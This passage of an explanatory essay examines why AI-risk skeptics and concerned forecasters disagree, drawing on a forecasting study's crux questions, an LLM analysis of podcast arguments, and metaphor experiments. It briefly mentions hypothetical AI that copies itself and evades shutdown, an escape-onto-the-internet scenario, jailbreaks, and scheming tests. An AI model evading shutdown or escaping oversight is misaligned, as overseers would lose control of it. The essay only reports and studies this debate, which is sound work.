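and *p* is the person's estimate. Take the report's imaginary participant, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. Her estimate for a "no" must then be 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%. With logarithms to base 10, her uncertainty is 0.217 now and will be 0.258 after a yes or 0.189 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is 0.213, so the question is worth about 0.0045 to her. That is 2% of what she would gain from a crystal ball that revealed whether the catastrophe will happen.

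No question had a very high value by this measure. Each participant's most informative question was worth 9.5% as much as the crystal ball to the median skeptic, and 5.3% as much to the median concerned participant. These percentages understate how informative the questions were, since a value of about 5% could come from an event with a one in five chance of happening that would cut someone's estimate from 25% to 6%.

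The table shows the median answers for seven of the questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the figures in a row needn't be consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: skeptics / concerned | Skeptics' estimate of catastrophe: if yes / if no | Concerned group's estimate: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 22.8% |
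| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% / 20% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 6% / 32.4% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 23.8% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
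| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 23.8% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 25% / 25% |

The concerned group would learn most from progress on alignment, while the skeptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power. The median member of either group would learn nothing from faster US growth, government testing of AI or AI-written apps.

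The answers about mathematics look odd in late 2026. The skeptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that AI would solve novel problems by 2030, and neither group expected this to change its risk estimate much. Yet Christiano gave the recent run of mathematical results as one reason for his alarm. Perhaps the participants did not imagine so many results arriving so quickly, or perhaps people are bad at predicting what will change their minds. Karger said he had seen no good data on whether people can forecast their own changes of mind.

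A longer-term question about explosive economic growth mattered more to the concerned group than any question that would resolve by 2030. Their median probability that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, compared with the skeptics' 2%. Ten participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five in favor of "less". Some thought that an AI able to transform the economy would have to be under control, while others thought it would be powerful enough to be dangerous.

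These results count against the idea that one near-term disagreement explains the rest, but they don't rule out a combination of several. Participants considered one event at a time, because 30 yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible combinations of answers. The skeptics' low estimates also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently give at most a one in ten chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or more, because a higher chance would imply a current estimate above 0.1%.

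People's existing views of AI may also have influenced these answers. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people asked to suppose an AI resists being shut down might imagine quite different events. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may think of a system defying a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may think of an incident that only technically meets the definition. They would then give different answers to the same question about what the event implies.

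### Blake, Yael and the best crux

A second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people should expect their disagreement to shrink once they learn the answer to a question. It is negative if they should expect to disagree more. The organizers calculated it for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

The best question for bringing people together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". It ranked first for 49 of the pairs. The table shows the answers of a pair in the middle of the range, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

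| | Blake, skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To calculate an expected gap, we need one probability for a yes. The organizers take the geometric mean of the two people's odds, which is √(15/85 × 31.5/68.5), or about 0.285. As a probability, that is 22.2%. The expected gap is then

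0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly lower figure of 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and seem to have applied the percentage reduction on that scale to the 22.7-point gap. With either figure, the best crux removes only about one point of the gap.

The gap between Blake and Yael narrows only if evaluators do not find the dangerous abilities by 2030. In that case, Yael will have seen years of progress without the abilities she feared, and her estimate will fall to 19.4%. If evaluators do find them, she will become much more worried and the gap will widen. Blake's estimate stays close to 0.2% in either case.

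If Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes is right, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, but if Blake's 15% is right, it is 20.9. A consistent forecaster cannot expect the answer to move their forecast in a particular direction, so the expected narrowing comes entirely from Blake's lower probability of a yes. Cruxes therefore work best for people who disagree strongly about whether the event will happen. Another skeptic, Flint, gave a yes a 1% chance, while Riley, from the concerned group, gave it 55%. On the logarithmic scale, the answer would settle 23% of their disagreement.

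However, if the gap between the medians is measured as the ratio of the groups' odds, a yes would narrow it more than a no. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, while the concerned group's median would stay at 25%, so the ratio would fall from 333 to 33. After a no, it would fall only to about 295. An alarming result would therefore raise the skeptics' estimates a great deal relative to where they started, but it adds little to the expected convergence because the skeptics gave it only a 1% chance.

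Even within the concerned group, people disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some would become more worried because dangerous AI had come sooner than they expected. Others would feel slightly better, since evaluators would have caught the problem in time for governments to react.

The question can't resolve to no until the end of 2030, though a yes could come sooner. By late 2026, the self-copying experiments that Müller and colleagues cite had made a yes look less far-fetched than it had to the skeptics in 2023. Copying alone isn't enough for a yes, which requires an evaluator to conclude that a model can do all three things outside a test. Still, Yael would have been reassured by uneventful years, and the years so far have not been entirely uneventful.

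### The next thousand years

The third hypothesis was that the groups disagree about what happens after 2030, which may be why events before then explain so little of their disagreement. At a participant's suggestion, the organizers asked everyone about a longer period and a wider range of harms. "Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The bad outcomes were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

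| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Bad outcome before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Bad outcome at any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The first row rules out different timelines as a simple explanation for the disagreement. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI, the final estimates imply that the skeptics put the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI at about 0.13%, and the concerned group put it at 23%. Assuming powerful AI arrives by 2100 hardly reduces the gap. The groups may have understood "powerful" differently, as Karger acknowledged, but the skeptics did not dismiss the technology.

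The skeptics doubted that AI would take over soon. They expected some important tasks to still need people long after AI could do most of them, as happened with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need physical skills to gain power over the physical world, and that it would acquire these more slowly than reasoning. Some thought AI might run out of useful training data. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a coordinated decision, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Much of this resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly.

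One skeptic said he would see the risk very differently "if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century". The two groups gave similar totals for the next thousand years, 30% and 40%, so it seems that many other skeptics agreed with him and that the dispute is largely about timing. Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, found this result important and alarming.

The totals make the groups look closer than they are, though, because they combine very different harms. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction before 2100 was 0.02% among skeptics and 12% in the concerned group. But the skeptics thought it slightly more likely that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being (4% compared with 2%). Adding the medians for the three kinds of extinction suggests that extinction makes up roughly 1% of the probability the skeptics gave to bad outcomes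 before 2100, and over 40% of the concerned group's. Participants gave no such breakdown for later centuries, so the skeptics' 30% might consist mostly of widespread misery.

The two groups also disagreed about what goals an AI would have. Skeptics thought that only a few of the many possible goals would involve killing everyone. Blake observed that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. People in the concerned group replied that an AI could kill people without having that as its goal, since it might need the resources they depend on or want to remove a possible threat. Skeptics gave low estimates despite expecting different kinds of AI. Several expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, while others expected agents that people or other AIs would keep under control, or a gradual merging of humans and machines.

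The question about AI displacing humans asked when AI would dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The wording used the concerned group's own comparison, and someone who thinks of AI as a tool may have had trouble answering. Three of the 11 skeptics said "never".

### Slow change, long arguments and trusted people

The fourth hypothesis was that the groups have different worldviews, which affect their views on much more than AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed about how fast the world changes, how far to trust theoretical arguments, and whose opinion counts.

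The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so they considered rapid extinction improbable from the start. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species that wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both groups' forecasts reflect these assumptions. The skeptics' forecast probability of a bad outcome averages about 0.1 percentage points a year until 2100 and much the same in the following century. The concerned group's average falls from about 0.45 points a year to 0.03 over the same periods. They seem to expect a single dangerous transition, after which the world will be mostly safe if people survive it. They were also more confident than the skeptics that survivors would live well.

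One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species died out once humans appeared. This person was apparently using those species as a reference class and changed the estimate when the frequency turned out to be different. This is only one case, but it is unusually direct evidence that someone can base an estimate on a metaphor and revise it after learning more about the facts behind the metaphor.

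The groups also disagreed about whether arguments with many steps help predict the future. Skeptics doubted that they do and wanted real examples of dangerous AI. The clearest evidence is how the groups responded to a possible theoretical solution to alignment, which both gave a 5% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appeared, the concerned group's median risk estimate would fall to 2%, while the skeptics' would not change. This is an imperfect test of trust in theory, because experts chosen by the concerned team would decide whether the solution counted.

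Trust in people followed a similar pattern. For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about researchers including Christiano, Soares and Ngo. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered it said their own estimates would not change at all if those researchers changed their minds. One explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and that any effect on their estimate would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds.

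This question would, on average, push the two groups apart. Riley's estimate of 30% would fall to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to become less worried, so the gap would most likely widen.

Rosenberg and colleagues think that when someone whose reasoning people trust changes their mind, people probably take it as a sign of important new information rather than following out of tribalism. The skeptics would also defer only partly. If the median superforecaster came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, the median skeptic in the project would raise their own estimate only to 1%.

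### Testing the worldview explanation

These differences are real, but the study does not show that they cause the gap in risk estimates. The researchers inferred the worldviews mainly from what participants wrote and said while defending their estimates. Someone who has settled on 0.1% will naturally talk about how slowly the world changes, just as someone at 25% will talk about extinct mammals. The researchers did not test whether giving participants a different worldview would change their estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this hypothesis was "much harder to get at with data" than the others and that he had no coherent account of the two worldviews.

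How the organizers chose participants makes it harder to explain why the groups differed. They selected people for their opposing views on AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, who usually favor forecasting from past frequencies, while people who take AI risk seriously had recommended the concerned participants. A difference in trust or reasoning could therefore come from professional training, reading or friends, and 22 people are too few to separate these influences. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that personality might matter too. The skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, so they may be more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would be more open to new experiences.

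One reader of the institute's summary offered a simpler explanation for the concerned group's reliance on theory. AI has never wiped out humanity, and no earlier technology could have done so and then run its own supply chains. Skeptics can simply cite this record, but anyone who predicts a break with it has to explain why the future will be different, which will probably take several steps. If this explanation is right, the concerned participants might rely on precedent as much as anyone else in a dispute where it supported their view.

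Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation but didn't think it helped the concerned group's case. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever drives people to make them, and that if such an argument fails to persuade people selected for good forecasting, it is a strong sign the argument is weak. The reader also thought AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased than superforecasters, because the researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%.

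The point about failed persuasion has some merit, but it assumes that skill at forecasting elections and prices carries over to forecasting AI over a century, which nobody has shown. The skeptics also failed to persuade a group that included several good forecasters.

A difference in worldview should also appear in disputes that have nothing to do with AI. The institute wants to know whether the concerned group also places more trust in long arguments on other subjects, and whether people who trust such arguments forecast better or worse. Karger has suggested asking how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If people who fear AI consistently gave more alarming answers, that would support the idea that they see the world as fragile in general. In the tournament, people who feared one danger tended to fear the others, which gives that idea some support.

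## The premises speakers use in recorded interviews

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) analyzed people's arguments more systematically than the eight-week study had. They used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI and find where optimists and pessimists first disagree. Fridman interviews researchers, executives and writers, typically for two or three hours. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a September 2026 revision added episodes and changed some results.

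### From a conversation to a chain of premises

Truong and colleagues treat an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises and sort premises into five types. Their examples come from interviews with LeCun and Yampolskiy.

| Type | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Says what a term covers | Existential risk means the destruction of humanity |
| Current fact | Says what is or was the case, without giving a cause | Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after release |
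| Forecast | Says what will happen, without giving a cause | Society will improve its guardrails as AI becomes more capable |
| Cause | Says that one thing produces or prevents another | A single failure of a superintelligent system could be fatal for humanity |
| Evaluation | Says that something is good or bad | Losing meaning and purpose is bad |

Two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately summarized what each guest said about AI and then turned the summaries into chains. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their outputs and produced the final version. The revised study covers episodes 1 to 493 and contains 1,943 conclusions about AI. Of these, 209 concern existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

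Speakers often leave premises unstated, so the models also added any premise a chain needed to reach its conclusion. In the revised version, 42.5% of evaluations, 39.7% of definitions and 32.3% of causal premises were unstated. Filling these gaps required assuming that each speaker was reasoning coherently. If a guest went straight from a picture of AI to a conclusion, the models would have added a causal step the guest never took, which can make a framing look like a causal belief.

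Two people checked 200 of the extracted chains. They found no invented content and accepted 196 without reservation. Human reviewers did not check the later stage, in which the models compared speakers with each other.

In that later stage, the models looked for pairs of conflicting premises, called divergences. A divergence is a derivative if it depends on another conflict between the same two speakers, and a root otherwise. If settling one dispute would make another disappear, the second is a derivative of the first.

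For example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk as unfalsifiable speculation, while Yudkowsky describes how an AI might find security holes, escape onto the internet and improve itself unobserved. The models identified two root disagreements between the men, one about whether such arguments contain anything testable and one about whether the escape story makes sense. Their disagreement about whether AI could destroy humanity derives from the second. Truong and colleagues conclude that a dispute that seems to be about the future is partly about what may count as evidence, much as in Cotra's comparison of science to a court.

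The two worker models both found a given conflict about existential risk 74% of the time, and both matched the final verdict on whether the conflict was a root 72.5% of the time. This is reasonable agreement for a difficult judgment, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

### Jet engines and perpetual motion

LeCun argues on the podcast that AGI will arrive gradually, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can control AI's behavior through design. Jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements, and he expects AI to become safe the same way. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control a superintelligent system indefinitely. In his view, defenders would have to protect everything while an attacker needs only one weakness, and the damage from a failure grows with the system's abilities.

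In the December version, the models looked for a single root in each pair, which for these two men was the conflict between "AI behavior can be controlled through design" and "Controlling AGI or superintelligence is fundamentally impossible". The models labeled the conflict factual, although both claims cover systems that nobody has built. The label reflects how flatly both men state their claims, so the five types partly measure phrasing. In the revised version, which allows several roots, the models found seven divergences between the two men, three of them roots.

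In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy's risk estimate is closely linked to a metaphor. Fridman, who introduces him as putting the risk at 99.99% with "many more nines", asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilization in the next hundred years. Yampolskiy answers with a comparison instead of a number. He likens controlling such a system to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers impossible in the same way as a perpetual motion machine. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because energy is conserved. Nobody knows of a similar law against safe AI, so Yampolskiy is assuming the impossibility he needs to prove.

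But he also gives a causal argument in the same answer. He says the victim of an ordinary hack gets a new password and moves on, but humanity would get only one chance with superintelligence. Its makers would have to produce the most complex software ever on the first try and keep it free of bugs for a century. This argument could lead to a very high estimate without the metaphor. If the chance of a fatal failure were 8.8% every year, the chance of getting through a hundred years would be 0.912¹⁰⁰, or about 0.01%. Someone who put the annual chance at 0.1% would get a total risk of about 10% from the same reasoning. The two would then disagree about the annual figure, which the transcript doesn't contain.

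The coding scheme has no category for analogies, so the models coded them inconsistently. In the December version, Yampolskiy's chain omits the perpetual-motion comparison and keeps only the claim that control is impossible, while the revised version lists the comparison as a definition. The December chains list Yampolskiy's comparison of open-source AI to distributing nuclear weapons as a fact. They also list LeCun's point about jet engines as a fact, with an unstated causal premise that AI safety will develop in a similar way.

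The revised version also lists the clash between the jet engine and perpetual motion comparisons as a separate disagreement, but classes it as derived from another. If that is correct, the two men chose comparisons that suited what they already believed about control, but a transcript can't show whether the belief or the comparison came first.

Truong and colleagues did not allow framing as a possible answer either. The models gave an answer outside the five types in only 31 of 21,524 divergences, and the researchers reassigned or excluded those. In one case, a model labeled two competing comparisons "analogical", and the researchers recoded the divergence as causal. The lack of framing conflicts in their results is therefore no evidence of how common such conflicts are.

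### What the roots were about

The next table gives each type's share of the roots, with the base rate in parentheses. The base rate is the share one would expect if roots fell on the speakers' premises at random. For example, 20 of the 43 premises in the December chains for LeCun and Yampolskiy were factual, so the base rate for a factual root in that pair was 47%.

| Type of root | Existential risk | Jobs | Companionship |
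|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluation | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.7%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

About two thirds of the roots in the existential-risk debate are causal claims or forecasts, which fits the eight-week study's finding that the two sides differ mainly over the long-run future. In the debate about jobs, people disagree most about whether new jobs will replace those AI takes over, as happened with earlier technologies. Values matter more in the debate about AI companions. The founder of a companion app said 80% of conversations made users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute such benefits in his own interview but preferred human company.

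These results support the causal explanation of the gap in risk estimates, but less strongly than the 40.1% suggests. A quarter of the roots are forecasts, which by definition are stated without a cause, so they show only that people expect different futures. Those expectations could come from evidence, a metaphor or a general sense of how fast the world changes.

The 7,477 pairs of conclusions in the existential-risk figures all come from the same 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. To allow for this, Truong and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the conclusions and recalculated the results. Causal roots exceeded their base rate by 6 to 17 percentage points, and forecasts exceeded theirs by 11 to 19. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because some speakers supplied several conclusions.

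The shares for causes and forecasts also changed little between versions of the paper. In December, causes made up 36.9% of the roots and forecasts 26.7%. Definitions, however, fell from 17.3% to 4.0%, and evaluations rose from 1.2% to 11.1%. The December figures would have given the verbal explanation considerable support, since definitions were then the root of a disagreement almost five times as often as expected by chance. Because the share of definitions depends so much on the procedure, it can't settle how much of the dispute is verbal.

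The coding may also be biased toward causal premises. In *Decoding cultural conflicts*, Koçak, Puranam and Yegin (2023) asked people to read about two managers who disagreed over a daycare center or a green technology. When the story gave no reason for the disagreement, readers rated a difference in causal beliefs higher (3.94 on a five-point scale) than a difference in moral beliefs (3.50). Truong and colleagues acknowledge that language models have also attributed too many such conflicts to causal beliefs. A model that labeled too many premises as causal throughout would raise both the base rate and the result, but one that did so only when comparing speakers would exaggerate the gap between the two figures.

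The low share of evaluations is easier to explain, because nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be bad. This premise can appear on both sides of a dispute, which raises the base rate without causing a conflict. Values could still affect how much evidence a person demands before worrying, but that would be hard to detect in a list of premises.

Podcast interviews record the reasons people give in public, which may not be the ones that persuaded them. Koçak and colleagues point out that people may be unable to say accurately why they hold a view, and executives have an obvious interest in sounding calm. Across all AI topics, industry leaders were more likely than academics to reach optimistic conclusions. This could be because interests shape opinions, or equally because optimists are more likely to start companies.

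Fridman also chose the guests, and in the December sample about 88% of those who discussed AI were men. The models mostly compared guests who had never debated each other on the podcast, and some of their interviews were recorded years apart. Two guests might seem to disagree about AI's future only because one spoke before ChatGPT was released and the other after.

The main limitation is that the models sorted conclusions into optimistic, neutral and pessimistic without recording probabilities. Yampolskiy's near-certainty and a worried guest's 10% both count as pessimistic, so even a perfect count of the premises could not show how much of the gap between those two estimates each premise explains.

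### Design against emergence

In the December version, the models sorted 518 causal roots about existential risk into 63 questions, which the researchers grouped by hand into 12 themes. They thought every theme contained the same disagreement between two views of AI. On the "design" side, people see AI as an artifact that its makers can shape and control. On the "emergence" side, people see its development as a process that produces abilities and behavior nobody intended. For example, the first group attributes the danger to human misuse, and the second to advanced AI itself. Truong and colleagues call these opposing worldviews and think they reflect different degrees of trust in human foresight.

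The revised version lists the arguments behind the roots, and many of them fit this description. Five speakers argued that AI is designed rather than evolved and so lacks a drive to dominate. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a very capable AI would pursue goals that conflict with human survival.

The opposition between design and emergence is a summary that the researchers imposed on the debate, and some arguments don't fit it. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten speakers, was that nobody has a credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a claim about timing. Four other speakers were optimistic because they expected good values to emerge without anyone designing them. They thought a truly intelligent system would understand ethics and would not pursue one goal at any cost. Seven speakers feared that governments or companies would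 use AI to control everyone else, a danger that would be greatest if the designers had succeeded completely.

A premise can act as a framing when people use it to interpret evidence. Yampolskiy cites jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards, as a sign that no AI system has been safe even at its own level of ability. Someone who accepts LeCun's comparison with jet engines would expect early failures and see them as how engineers learn. Good behavior is also compatible with both views, since Yampolskiy allows that developers may do a "good job with GPT-5, six, seven" and still lose control later.

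Some of the underlying questions are causal. Researchers can test whether a safeguard that works on one model still works on a more capable one, and whether developers can predict a new ability before it appears. Repeated failures as models improved would favor the emergence side, and a long record of successful predictions would favor the design side. Truong and colleagues think research could directly test some themes, such as the effects of regulation. For others, such as whether people can keep control, they think it could only narrow the range of plausible answers. They doubt that evidence can do much to settle whether the danger is inherent in advanced AI.

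The hardest part to test is whether results from today's models carry over to systems more intelligent than the people testing them. Until such systems exist, both sides have to extrapolate, and their risk estimates will depend partly on whether they think the history of jet engines is a fair guide.

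## Experiments on metaphor, framing and cultural worldview

We can't tell from transcripts whether LeCun's jet engine comparison shaped his trust in engineers or only expresses it. Experimenters can test whether a comparison affects people's judgments by randomly assigning them different ones. If the groups then reach different judgments, the comparisons caused the difference. Psychologists have run such experiments most thoroughly on crime, and a few have run them on AI.

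### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical crime figures in both versions. The students then wrote what they thought Addison should do. Coders who did not know which version a student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and harsher penalties, and reform, such as better schools and less poverty. In the beast group, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% in the virus group.

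Hardly anyone noticed the metaphor's influence. When the students underlined the part of the report that had affected them most, only 3% chose the metaphor, and the great majority chose the statistics. If the same is true of people who estimate AI risk, asking them for their reasons won't reveal whether a metaphor influenced their estimates.

Four online experiments tested how the effect works. Changing a single word, "beast" or "virus", was enough to produce it. The effect disappeared when people gave a synonym for one of these words and then read a report without the metaphor, so the word did not work simply by bringing cages or vaccines to mind. In another experiment, people chose one of four topics to investigate before giving advice. The beast group chose police or prisons more often than the virus group when the metaphor came in the first sentence of the report, but the metaphor made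 no difference when it came in the last.

If a metaphor affects people only when it comes before the facts, it probably changes how they interpret those facts. Under the framing explanation, a frame likewise shapes whether people interpret a hack by AI agents as a security lapse or an early sign of danger. However, the two experiments that varied the metaphor's position each had fewer than 200 usable answers, and later attempts to reproduce the basic effect gave mixed results.

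### The dispute over replication

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments based on Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2013 paper *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, in which people chose policies from a list. They added a neutral version of the crime report, "Crime is a problem", and versions without phrases that might reinforce either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". In two of the experiments, they also asked for people's opinions before they read the report.

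None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three were too small to rule out a weak effect, so the fourth had 1,026 participants. Reading about crime did seem to affect opinions, because in both experiments that measured them beforehand, people favored enforcement more after reading, whichever version they had. A study of AI metaphors would need a neutral version, because simply reading about catastrophe might change everyone's estimate.

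In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that people had come to see one of the policies, neighborhood watch programs, differently. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated the programs 59 on average in 2011 but 37 in 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the programs as reform, people who read the beast metaphor were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement than those who read the virus metaphor, both in the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues and in a new one.

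The new ratings justify the change, but the authors applied it to results that were already known, and the findings depend heavily on it. Under the old classification, their statistical model of the combined data showed virus readers leaning more toward enforcement than beast readers. Under the new one, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers chose enforcement. Among 876 people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The difference became statistically significant only in a model that also accounted for age, sex and politics.

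The authors then ran a cleaner test with only two options, more street patrols or better education. The metaphor made a difference of almost eight percentage points, less than half the original effect. The table gives the share of people in each experiment who chose enforcement, using the old classification for Steen and colleagues' experiment.

| Experiment | Answers | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
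| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, word only in a synonym task | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 2011, topic to investigate, metaphor first | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, topic to investigate, metaphor last | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues, largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% |

In the two-option experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the difference made by the metaphor. In 2011, by contrast, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported that the metaphor made a larger difference than political party.

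Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, analyzed answers from 115 people and reported a successful replication. But the result relied on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and on leaving out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant. The most plausible reading of all these experiments is that the metaphor has some effect, but one well below the original 18 points.

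### The average effect

Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, combined results from studies on many topics. They found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and changing people's attitudes, which accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in attitudes.

A later analysis of 91 experiments on political topics, with nearly 35,000 participants, found that metaphors had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. This means the average person who read a metaphor ended up further in its direction than about 54% of those who read a literal message, compared with 50% if metaphors had no effect.

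The effect varied around the average depending on how metaphor was used. Changing only the wording had an effect of 0.04. Organizing a whole message around a comparison, such as reporting an election as a contest over who is ahead, had an effect of 0.22, even when the message used no obviously metaphorical words. The deep metaphors in the AI debate are more like this second use. But a message built around a different comparison usually has different content as well, so part of the 0.22 may come from that content rather than the comparison. Effects were also larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10), and an estimate of risk is a belief. There were some signs that studies with small effects were less likely to be published in journals.

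In a broad 2024 review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, including Thibodeau, call linguistic framing powerful but say its effects "are not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. AI researchers have had many chances to do this. Most have often heard AI described both as a tool and as a rival, so one more comparison should affect them less than it affects someone who has never thought about the question.

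### Describing AI to people who use it

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues varied the metaphor used to describe a chatbot but not the chatbot's behavior. The 260 participants believed they were working with an AI system, but its replies came from a person who did not know which metaphor each participant had read. Participants rated the chatbot higher when the metaphor suggested low competence than when it suggested high competence, perhaps because modest expectations are easier to meet. In a separate study, however, people who had not yet tried a system were more attracted to one that sounded competent.

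A metaphor can therefore have opposite effects before and after people have some experience with an AI system. Someone who has heard AI described as a superior species and then watches it fail to book a flight may become less worried than someone who expected a clumsy tool. An experiment that measures opinions immediately after people read a metaphor could find the opposite of the metaphor's lasting effect.

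MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes an experiment in which 310 people talked to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about users, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. In the first group, 79% accepted that the chatbot was neutral, and 88% of the second group believed that it cared, but only 44% of the third group believed the warning.

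People who thought the chatbot cared also wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly. Those who distrusted it had increasingly negative conversations. Each group helped to create evidence for what it already believed. Something similar could happen when researchers test AI for dangerous behavior, if those who picture a model as a schemer design more tests to catch it scheming and so find misbehavior more often. But the experimenters had told participants what the chatbot's motives supposedly were, so participants' beliefs may have had more to do with trusting the experimenters than with adopting a metaphor.

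Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, came closer to testing the contrast between AI as an agent and AI as a tool. They wrote two descriptions of each of 16 fictional products, including self-driving vehicles, drones and a legal adviser. One description used human-like terms, such as "decide", "choose" or "neurons", and the other avoided them. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, with one product in each pair described in human-like terms, and picked the one they would trust more or expect to work better. Overall, they were no more likely to pick the one described in human-like terms, though the results varied with the product and the kind of language.

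This is some evidence that describing AI as an agent does not have a strong general effect. But trust may be the wrong thing to measure. People might see a system that seems to make its own decisions as both more capable and more dangerous, and these impressions could cancel out when they say which product they would trust.

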